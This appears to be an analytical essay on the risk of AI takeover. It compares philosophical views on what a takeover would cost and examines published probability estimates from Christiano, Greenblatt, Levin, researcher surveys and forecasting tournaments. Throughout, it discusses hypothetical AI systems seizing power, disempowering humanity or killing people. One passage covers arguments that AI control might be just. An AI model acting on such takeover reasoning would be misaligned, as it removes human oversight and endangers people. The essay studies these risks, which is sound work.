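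Bales leaves open whether humanity would have lost its power if it flourished but ran only Earth. He adds that once people and AI systems shared a civilisation, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence, if their interests mattered morally and they outnumbered people. But that wouldn't make it a good idea to create them in the first place.

Another question is whether people ought to have power over AI systems at all. Chin and colleagues describe Nyholm's argument that controlling yourself is usually good but controlling others, as in slavery, is not. If AI systems can be wronged, human control over them needs a justification too. Carlsmith largely agrees. He doesn't claim that people have a deep right to power over the systems they build, but he worries that people might lose control before they understand what is at stake, including whether they ought to share power.

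### The last step of Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's report sets out an argument that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls it a leading formulation. Most of the argument's steps concern whether people will build such systems and lose power to them. The last step is that if nearly all humans permanently and unintentionally lose power, this is an existential catastrophe.

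An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the ways human civilisation could realistically develop. After a takeover, the AI systems' aims would determine what happened to almost everything within reach, and there is no obvious reason those aims would lead to anything valuable. People might live well on one planet while the rest of space went to waste. Greenblatt likewise expects the future to be much less good after a takeover even if humanity survives.

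Carlsmith gives this step a probability of 95 per cent, according to a workshop poster from Imperial College London. But the step covers every kind of permanent, unintended disempowerment, including extinction, so the figure doesn't show how confident he is about a takeover that leaves everyone alive.

The remaining 5 per cent allows for AI systems that would use the future well. They might do so if all sufficiently intelligent minds come to want the same things because those things are objectively right. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing, since a computer programmed to lose at chess wouldn't conclude that it ought to win, or relieve poverty instead, just because it became more intelligent. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents have strategic reasons to cooperate, but thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI systems are much stronger than people. The AI systems might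 also have good experiences or share some human aims.

He acknowledges that existential catastrophe is hard to define. If it means that the best possible future is no longer open, a takeover might not count, since the AI systems could always hand power back, however unlikely that was. If it means a large fall in the expected value of the future, discovering that the universe is smaller than we thought would count as one. He doesn't try to resolve this. The choice of definition matters little for extinction but a great deal for a takeover by AI systems that keep people alive, because they might one day return some power.

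The word "unintentional" also matters, because Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right but wants people to choose it knowingly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that letting aligned AI make decisions could be very good, since people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. On this view, refusing could be a grave mistake. This is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, because deliberately handing power to AI systems that do what people want is very different from a takeover.

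### Would a civilisation of AI systems be worth anything?

In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems would make good successors to humanity. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather put it in charge of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction has a value of zero, the AI's future must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as the future with aligned AI to pass this test. Christiano thought at least some unaligned systems would pass. He guessed that what unaligned AI systems achieved on their own terms might recover 25 per cent of the expected value that people would lose by building them, but said that further thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

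Christiano also distinguished an AI whose own welfare matters from an AI that would do something good with the universe. We might owe kindness to a conscious AI without having any reason to let it control the galaxy. He worried that people would confuse the two, especially once companies could design AI systems to seem sympathetic. He thought corporations were as good a comparison for AI systems as children, the comparison people tend to make when they expect to approve of whatever the systems do. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit.

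Christiano's example of a good successor was deliberately far-fetched. In it, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation like ours, check that its members are kind, and hand over the real world to them. He compared this to helping aliens, whom we should treat as we would want them to treat us. One reader objected that we would welcome such a civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours, so it would be aligned in the sense that matters. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it supports Christiano's broader point that an AI doesn't have to follow human instructions to do something good. He still thought people should try to build aligned AI, because that would give them more time to think before making an irreversible choice.

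Barnett is more optimistic. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that, by the standard of total utilitarianism, it is unclear whether a future run by unaligned AI systems would be worse than one run by people. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing or satisfied preferences, whoever has them. An AI that wants paperclips might enjoy getting them, just as people enjoy owning luxury watches, and its enjoyment would count towards that total.

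This assumes that AI systems would be conscious, or that satisfied preferences have value even without consciousness. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably not rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AI systems could process it similarly. He also expects unaligned systems to learn many human ideas about value, because developers train them on human writing.

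Barnett also thinks people are worse utilitarians than the usual comparison assumes. Few of them want to fill the universe with happy beings, and when they breed conscious creatures in large numbers, they do it mostly for food. He expects that people in control of aligned AI would spend most of their resources on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AI systems they created would then depend mainly on whether such systems were cheap and useful, as it would if unaligned AI systems were in charge.

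The best reply is that a small group of altruists might account for most of the value. Suppose people divide up 100 units of resources. Ordinary owners use 99, and each unit produces 1 unit of wellbeing as a by-product. Altruists use the remaining unit specifically to create wellbeing, so they get 1,000 units out of it. The altruists control 1 per cent of the resources but create 91 per cent of the wellbeing. If AI systems took over and none were altruists, the total would fall from 1,099 to 100, even if they were all conscious and content. If altruistic AI systems owned 2 per cent of the resources, however, the total would be almost twice as high as under people.

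Barnett could be right that most people aren't utilitarians and still be wrong about the future, or the other way round, because the value of the future depends on whether AI systems would include at least as many altruists as humanity does. They might, because they are trained on human writing. A takeover would be some evidence against this, since altruistic AI systems would probably have been reluctant to seize power by force. Critics also expect people to become more altruistic after a long period of reflection, which would make human control more valuable. Barnett's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a future without humans would be worthless, but a weak reason to expect it to be just as good. It also doesn't rule out that indifferent AI systems would create suffering.

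### Takeover by AI or by people

In these comparisons, the people who keep control are usually humanity as a whole, but a small group might instead seize power using AI systems that obey it. In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that this could be worse than an AI takeover. He thinks a typical AI system of roughly human ability would probably meet human moral standards better than a typical person. He argues that today's models are already more patient and less selfish than most people, and that developers can watch their behaviour and change what they reward, whereas evolution often rewarded people for cruelty.

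The comparison changes once we assume that an AI system or a person has taken over. If an AI system did it, the attempt to make it behave well probably failed badly. If a person did it, he is unusually selfish and hungry for power, but still human. Davidson thought that taking over counted more heavily against the AI system than against the person, and he found it hard to say which takeover would be worse overall.

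One clear advantage of a human ruler, for people now alive, is that he also needs air and a habitable planet. He probably wants other people around, too. But he may want revenge or admiration, or want everyone to follow his religion, and such aims could make life miserable for the people he spared. Unlike past tyrants, a ruler with obedient AI systems would not need many human soldiers or officials, and he might live for a very long time. Some people think permanent servitude under such a ruler would be worse than death.

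The long-run future depends a lot on what the ruler does with resources he can't use himself. Nobody can enjoy a billion galaxies, so even a fairly selfish ruler might give most of them away or let others decide what to do with them. An AI system that could always use more resources to pursue its goals would have none to spare. But a cruel or fanatical ruler could spoil the future as thoroughly as a misaligned AI system could.

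### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022 Soares described seven steps on which to place possible futures:

- Strong utopia: the future achieves at least 95 per cent of its potential value.
- Weak utopia: it loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with greatly improved human civilisations.
- Pretty good: it is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with people about as happy as a fairly happy person in 2022.
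- Conscious "meh": it is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and it contains plenty of conscious experience.
- Unconscious "meh": it has about as much value as the last step, but contains little or no conscious experience.
- Weak dystopia: it is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia: it is about as bad as physics allows.

Soares thought misaligned AI would most likely lead to an unconscious "meh" outcome, in which space is full of objects that nobody enjoys. Sparing humanity would barely change this rating, because eight billion happy people on one planet are almost nothing compared with the reachable universe. Barnett's arguments suggest that a future run by AI systems could be at least conscious "meh" and perhaps pretty good. Both consider the same kind of takeover, but they disagree about whether the AI systems that took over would be conscious and what they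 would want.

People could also waste the future without losing control. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays led by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that survival alone is unlikely to lead to a future close to as good as it could be. Earlier societies committed moral catastrophes that few people noticed at the time, and ours may be doing the same. The essays also consider whether the value of a future is the product of several factors, so that doing badly on one would greatly reduce the total. If there were five factors and people got each half right, they would achieve only about 3 per cent of what was possible.

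How much is lost in a takeover depends partly on what people would have achieved without one. If people would have achieved 100 per cent of the future's potential and AI systems would achieve 2 per cent, the loss is 98 percentage points. If people would have achieved only 10 per cent, the loss is 8 points. A pessimist about humanity might therefore think a takeover less of a disaster than an optimist would, even if they agree about what AI systems would achieve.

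But pessimism about what people will do by default isn't a good reason to let them lose power. People who keep control can notice their mistakes and do better, and their 10 per cent might become 50. After a permanent takeover, they would depend on the AI systems to notice and correct mistakes for them. The essays also discuss whether a minority trying to do what is good could get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. Trade helps only if the minority has something to offer, and people who have lost all their power have very little.

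### Where the larger loss lies

Parfit thought that going from a war that kills 99 per cent of people to one that kills everyone was a greater loss than going from peace to the first war, because the second war destroys the whole future. An AI takeover that kills everyone might lose less of the future than a war that does, if the AI systems go on to build a civilisation worth having. Barnett argues that an asteroid would leave nobody behind, whereas AI systems would probably spread through space after humanity was gone. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* uses the same contrast to argue that the case for avoiding extinction by asteroid doesn't simply carry over to AI.

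Most people don't share Parfit's judgement when they first hear the question. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked more than a thousand British adults a version of it in which the catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Only about 23 per cent thought the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying was worse than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying.

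The researchers gave other groups different versions:

| What the question described | Thought the step to extinction was worse |
|---|---|
| People die | 23% |
| Zebras die | 44% |
| People can no longer have children, but nobody is killed | 47% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| People die, but if any survive, humanity goes on to a very long and much better future | 77% |

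The answers suggest that many people concentrate on the victims when they imagine mass death, and think about the future only when there are fewer deaths to distract them or someone points it out. The last result shows that they care about the quality of the future as well as its length. The experiment didn't cover takeovers, but it suggests that people might judge a takeover that killed no one mildly until someone described what it would do to the future, and that their answers would depend heavily on the description.

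### Four outcomes, two ways of counting

We can use made-up numbers to show how two reasonable people would rank the same outcomes. For people now alive, 100 means everyone has a good life under human rule, and 0 means everyone dies at once. For the long-run future, 100 is what humanity would achieve if it kept control without a disaster, and 0 is an empty universe.

| Outcome | People now alive | Long-run future |
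|---|---|---|
| A failed takeover kills half of humanity, and the survivors rebuild | 45 | 95 |
| AI systems take over and everyone lives comfortably on Earth, but the rest of space is wasted | 95 | Almost 0 |
| AI systems kill everyone and create a happy civilisation of their own | 0 | 40 |
| AI systems kill everyone and fill space with machines that feel nothing | 0 | 0 |

The failed takeover scores 45 for people now alive because half of them survive, with lives 90 per cent as good as before. It scores 95 for the future because there is a small chance that the survivors never recover. The comfortable takeover loses five points because people no longer govern themselves.

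People who agree on every fact in the table can still rank the scenarios differently. Someone who counts only present people prefers the comfortable takeover to the failed one, and doesn't care which civilisation follows extinction. If they counted all future value instead, they would put the failed takeover first, even though it kills four billion people, and would prefer human extinction by happy AI systems to the comfortable takeover.

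Most people probably care about both columns. In a weighted average of the two, the comfortable takeover scores higher than the failed one only if present people get more than about 66 per cent of the weight. It scores higher than extinction followed by a happy AI civilisation if they get more than about 30 per cent. These thresholds depend on the invented scores, but they show that a person can rank survival without power above extinction and still consider it a terrible loss.

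Other moral views don't fit either column. Barnett describes what he calls "human species preservationism", which puts the survival of humanity above the interests of the people now alive. Someone who holds this view would prefer any outcome with surviving humans to the happy AI civilisation, however much wellbeing that contained. They might also accept delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, that reduction would save about 80 million of the people now alive, but the delay would lead to billions of deaths among them. Barnett rejects the view because he thinks it discriminates by species. But someone might also prefer humanity because of its history and relationships, or because it was here first.

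The near-zero score for the comfortable takeover depends on the assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. Views of this kind are unbounded. On a bounded view, extra lives add less and less once there are enough of them. Suppose that the first 10<sup>14</sup> good lives achieve half of all possible value, and that for any number of lives N:

share of possible value = N / (N + 10<sup>14</sup>)

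Bostrom calculates that there could be about 10<sup>16</sup> of those lives if people lived on Earth for another billion years. The share would then be 99 per cent, even though AI systems had wasted every other planet. On this view, a comfortable takeover might lose hardly any of the future's value, as long as the AI systems kept humanity alive and well for the whole billion years.

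## Published estimates and how they are built

A "20 per cent chance of doom" from AI might mean the chance that AI systems take over, that most people die, that everyone dies, or that the future is permanently worse than it could have been. One person can give these four events very different probabilities without contradicting themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a process that wrecked the world's institutions would cause extinction only if some further mechanism eliminated the survivors. Mass death doesn't require a takeover, since AI might help people kill each other in a war that leaves no AI system in control.

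The probabilities fit together like this:

chance that most people die = (chance of a takeover × chance that most people die if one happens) + chance that most people die without one

Two people can therefore give similar estimates of the chance of a takeover that kills most people, while disagreeing about how likely takeover is and how likely it would be to kill that many. Someone who gives takeover a 12 per cent chance and thinks 90 per cent of takeovers would kill most people gets about 11 per cent. Someone who gives takeover a 50 per cent chance and thinks 20 per cent would do so gets 10 per cent.

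### Christiano's guesses from 2023

In 2023 Christiano told the podcast Bankless that he saw perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI systems would take over and leave many or even most people dead. *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* (Al-Sibai, Futurism), an article about the interview, used the top of his range in its headline. Christiano then published a list of separate guesses, largely because he had seen people misinterpret numbers he gave on a podcast.

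| Event | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly worse, for any of these reasons | 46% |

Christiano's estimates for most people dying and for a ruined future cover the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete, and he puts almost all of the takeover risk in the same period. The 22 per cent chance of takeover consists of 15 points for takeover by AI systems that people build and 7 for takeover by systems that those AIs go on to build. The last row is the sum of 22, 9 and 15. It leaves out the 11 per cent for takeovers in which most people die because the 22 already includes it. Christiano's total chance that most people die is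 11 plus 9, or 20 per cent.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless includes Christiano's 46 per cent in a list of estimates of extinction risk that runs from below 0.01 to 99.9 per cent. The paper then notes that people define "doom" in different ways, but a reader who looks only at the list will think he gave mass death more than twice the probability he did. About half of his 46 per cent is for outcomes other than AI takeover, and he wouldn't describe all of it as risk "from AI".

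Christiano's figures also assume that people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. Without such efforts, he thought the chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build would be about 50 per cent instead of 15. One commenter's estimate of 95 per cent or more is not directly comparable with Christiano's 22 per cent, because it is the chance of things going badly if governments did nothing effective.

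Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11 per cent, which together imply a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill most people. He gave a similar estimate in his reply to Soares's essay, putting the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent rather than 99 per cent.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that a takeover has happened and estimates two quantities. The first is the chance of extinction, which he defines as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. The second is expected deaths, the share of people who die averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If there were an even chance that everyone died or nobody did, expected deaths would be 50 per cent, even though neither outcome would kill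 half of humanity.

He starts with industrial expansion, combining his 85 per cent chance of slight care with his 20 per cent chance that it fails to protect people:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to a 70 per cent chance that slight care exists and is enough. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI systems care much more than slightly, meaning more than a thousandth of everything they care about. That lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which would help people a little more. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

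Expected deaths from expansion are then about 30 per cent. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, outcomes where a large share of people die but some survive contribute 7, and outcomes with fewer deaths contribute about 7.

He adds to this the guesses described earlier. He puts the chance of extinction from an active wish to harm people at 4 per cent. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, he gives a 5 per cent chance that the struggle for power will, and he estimates that this struggle kills 25 per cent of people on average.

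Humanity survives only if it escapes all three dangers. Treating them as independent gives:

chance of survival = 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

That leaves a 22 per cent chance of extinction, which Greenblatt gives as about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die, so:

expected deaths = 25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

He rounds this to 50 per cent, or about four billion people.

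Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets 35 per cent, but combining his other estimates gives nearly the same figure. If humanity survives, he estimates that industrial expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the struggle about 21 per cent, and active motives perhaps 3 per cent. Multiplying the shares who live through each gives 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 0.64, so about 36 per cent die. His estimates are therefore consistent with one another, though the inputs may still be wrong.

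### What happens when one input changes

The result depends mostly on the chance that the AI systems care at least slightly about keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if they had no such motive. He puts the chance that they have none at 15 per cent, which is also his chance of extinction from industrial expansion. If we assume that the extinction figure comes from the chance of no motive and hold everything else fixed, we can recalculate the result for different chances of slight care. The reader of his notes who thought slight care unlikely put its chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, so the last row uses 12.5 per cent.

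| Chance of slight care | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 12.5% (his reader) | 89% | 93% |

This disagreement raises the estimate from "half of humanity on average" to "almost certainly everyone". No other input changes it as much. Ignoring active motives lowers Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths from 50 to about 47 per cent of humanity. Assuming that the struggle for power kills nobody lowers it to about 34 per cent.

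Greenblatt and Christiano both arrive at roughly 50 per cent, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates rely on the same consideration. Christiano wrote that human survival after a takeover depends primarily on AI systems caring a small amount about people, and an error in that view would affect both estimates.

### Levin's reply

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt online, expects superintelligent AI to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant alive in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Given a takeover, he puts expected deaths at about 89 per cent of people.

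Levin's main reason is that people would fight back desperately if the oceans were about to boil, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He also thinks defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse, as when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals and the death rate jumps. He compares takeovers with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, because few combinations of speed and angle are survivable for only some of the passengers. Finally, he expects a rogue AI to be erratic, like today's models when they slip into a malicious persona, so he doubts that it would calmly work out how few galaxies it would lose by sparing people.

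These are decent arguments against expecting half of humanity to die, but disasters of intermediate size do happen. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people and then subsided. In another online discussion, one participant estimated, with low confidence, that a large war, a mass slaughter to keep control, or severe environmental damage would kill around a billion people.

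But removing the middling outcomes can't by itself raise expected deaths from 50 to 89 per cent. An even chance of no deaths and extinction also averages 50. The difference comes from how Levin gets from his three probabilities to a figure for takeovers. He doesn't show the step, but this reproduces his number:

(29 + half of 8) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 89%

The calculation counts only the first two outcomes as takeovers, so it leaves out the 63 per cent in which almost everyone lives. This assumes that no AI takeover would spare almost everyone. If 20 of those 63 points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, expected deaths would be 33 / 57, or 58 per cent. If 29 were, the result would be 50 per cent, the same as Greenblatt's.

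Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how often AI systems that take over leave nearly everyone alive. Greenblatt thinks this is common because AIs would commonly care slightly about people, and slight care is usually enough. Levin thinks an AI would rarely care just enough to choose a non-lethal route to power, yet too little to mind killing billions as a side effect. That is a reason to doubt that slight care would protect people, but his calculation leaves out AIs that care somewhat more and could take over without killing many people.

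### Estimates from historical comparisons

Another method starts from how often comparable events have turned out badly. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked at what happened to other animals when humans arrived, how much governments and corporations control, how often products prove defective, and how past inventions that seemed threatening turned out. Unusually, the paper gives separate estimates for extinction and control.

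The method for inventions shows how much such estimates depend on counting. If n threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, a standard statistical rule gives the next one this chance of doing so:

chance = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is about 6 per cent when based on seven broad kinds of invention and about 0.6 per cent when based on 80 individual inventions. Freitas-Groff's own results for this comparison range from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent.

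Depending on how the comparisons are combined, the estimated chance that AI more capable than people causes extinction by 2070 averages between 0.03 and 4 per cent. The estimated share of humanity's current resources that such AI comes to control averages between 16 and 26 per cent. Freitas-Groff concludes that we should expect AI to control far more of the world than the odds of extinction would suggest, and that existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the two.

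The second figure is an expected share of control, not a chance of takeover. A value of 20 per cent could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that it controls a fifth. The figure also includes control that benefits people. The document describes itself as a rough exercise, and none of its comparisons involves people making something more capable than themselves.

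### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. She collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

The best-known question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for 2023. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the new edition. The median is the middle answer, while a few very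 high answers can pull up the mean. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. IFLScience wrongly reported the 5 per cent median as a mean.

Grace tests whether wording affects the answers by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the question. In 2023 about half answered the general version, about a quarter answered one limited to the next hundred years, and the rest answered one about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all respondents were also asked separately about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 10 per cent for the version about inability to control AI and 5 per cent for each of the other three questions.

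That result is odd, because disasters caused by a failure to control AI are only some of the disasters AI could cause. They can't be more likely than the whole group, yet their median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question. A rise in the median from 5 to 10 per cent between editions is therefore no bigger than the effect of changing a few words, although the general question was the same in both years.

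All three main versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so, like the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, they can't show how many deaths respondents expect. Some respondents might also leave out comfortable disempowerment because it isn't "similarly severe". Suppose, for illustration, that the mean of about 18 per cent referred entirely to AI takeovers. Greenblatt's figures, on which about a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, would then imply a 4.5 per cent chance of extinction. Levin's, on which 29 of every 37 takeovers end in extinction or something very close to it, would imply about 14 per cent for those outcomes, and the survey is compatible with both estimates.

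### Who answers, and who doesn't

For the latest edition of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the places AI Impacts used to build its list.

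Critics worry that researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond to surveys about it. Commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano worked through an example in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. In that case, about 20 per cent of all researchers would give extinction or something similar a 10 per cent chance, compared with 40 per cent of respondents. Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation doesn't mention risk, about 95 per cent of those who start the survey finish it, and in 2023 respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

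Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question. Asking for a probability of extinction does suggest that extinction is a serious possibility. But respondents could answer zero, and Grace points out that half of them had first considered everyday risks such as misinformation. The criticism is a better reason not to read much into the exact number than to doubt the finding that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible.

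Who is asked can affect the answers more than how the question is worded. At a public event at Harvard, an audience that had chosen to attend gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on an adapted version of the question, although this version asked about unimpeded AI development, which would also raise the answers. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that in November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it. That question also combined extinction with loss of control.

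### Forecasts that count the dead

The Forecasting Research Institute separates outcomes by the number of deaths. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

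| By 2100, because of AI | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed sharply about the level of risk but much less about the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that AI experts put this share at about one in four and superforecasters at about one in six. These ratios are approximate, because the median person for one question needn't be the median person for the other. They are close to Greenblatt's 25 per cent but can't confirm it, because his estimate is conditional on a takeover, while these are conditional on mass death caused by AI in any way.

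The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026 with questions about AI catastrophes under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is still a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
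|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. A forecast that doesn't specify how fast AI improves is some average of the two columns. People who agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be may therefore give different totals because they disagree about when it will arrive.

The same experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. A headline could accurately give either this figure or the 2 per cent as the chance of an "AI disaster".

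None of these highlights includes a forecast of a takeover that leaves most people alive. The panel considered whether democracies will turn authoritarian, but people could rule those states. An opinion poll comes closest to separating loss of control from destruction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. At least some Americans therefore consider loss of control likely but destruction unlikely. The poll doesn't show exactly how many hold that view, and "somewhat likely" could mean 20 per cent to one person and 60 to another.

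### Personal estimates since September 2026

Public interest in these numbers grew in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Others gave higher figures under different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 per cent without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

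Hubinger's estimate has a time limit, Irving's has none, and Williams's excludes all futures in which governments or companies act, so the three can't be averaged or ranked. Christiano gave no number in his statement that month, and he was describing a different event. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His 2023 figures imply that such a loss of control would have only about a 50% chance of killing most people.

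Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave extinction a probability of at least 10 per cent. Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

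Estimates of 10 per cent are common. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also called 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". People who know that others have said 10 per cent may find it easier to give the same answer. AI models seem to repeat the figure too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0 per cent to the AI Impacts question. The middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower spread than among human experts. According to the paper, the models are probably repeating published polls, so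 their agreement adds no new evidence.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

All these estimates are human judgements, some more structured than others, and none has a track record on this question. Superforecasters built their track records on events that happen within months or a few years, often of a kind that has happened before. An AI takeover has never happened, and if one killed everyone, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Even an outcome that people could observe would be weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, since events with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen.

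Christiano tells readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next. Someone replied with fairly similar guesses, 24 per cent for takeover and 15 to 20 per cent for everyone dying, but thought the similarity mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. Grace also calls her respondents' forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which the surveys are good enough to do.

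The final figure in Greenblatt's calculation is no more reliable than its inputs, but the calculation shows that anyone who wants to change Greenblatt's mind should first argue about whether AIs would care slightly about humans. He doubts that people should act differently even if expected deaths were 90 per cent instead of 25. That is reasonable advice for someone trying to prevent a takeover, which would be terrible either way. It is less helpful to someone deciding how much effort to put into making a takeover less deadly, because the value of that work depends on how many people would otherwise die and why.

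## Measures meant to make a failure less harmful

Greenblatt thinks the numbers should seldom change what people do, and he applies this to the risk of extinction too. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says that on typical worldviews it makes little difference whether a takeover would have a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, because people would lose power either way.

The expected death toll can still matter to someone who counts only people now alive and expects great benefits from AI. Suppose delaying the most advanced AI by a year would lower the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. The delay would save 72 million lives in expectation if a takeover would kill 90 per cent of people on average, and 20 million if it would kill 25 per cent. About 60 million people die each year, so someone who thought advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths would accept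 the delay in the first case and reject it in the second. Anyone who also gives much weight to the long-run future would probably accept it in both.

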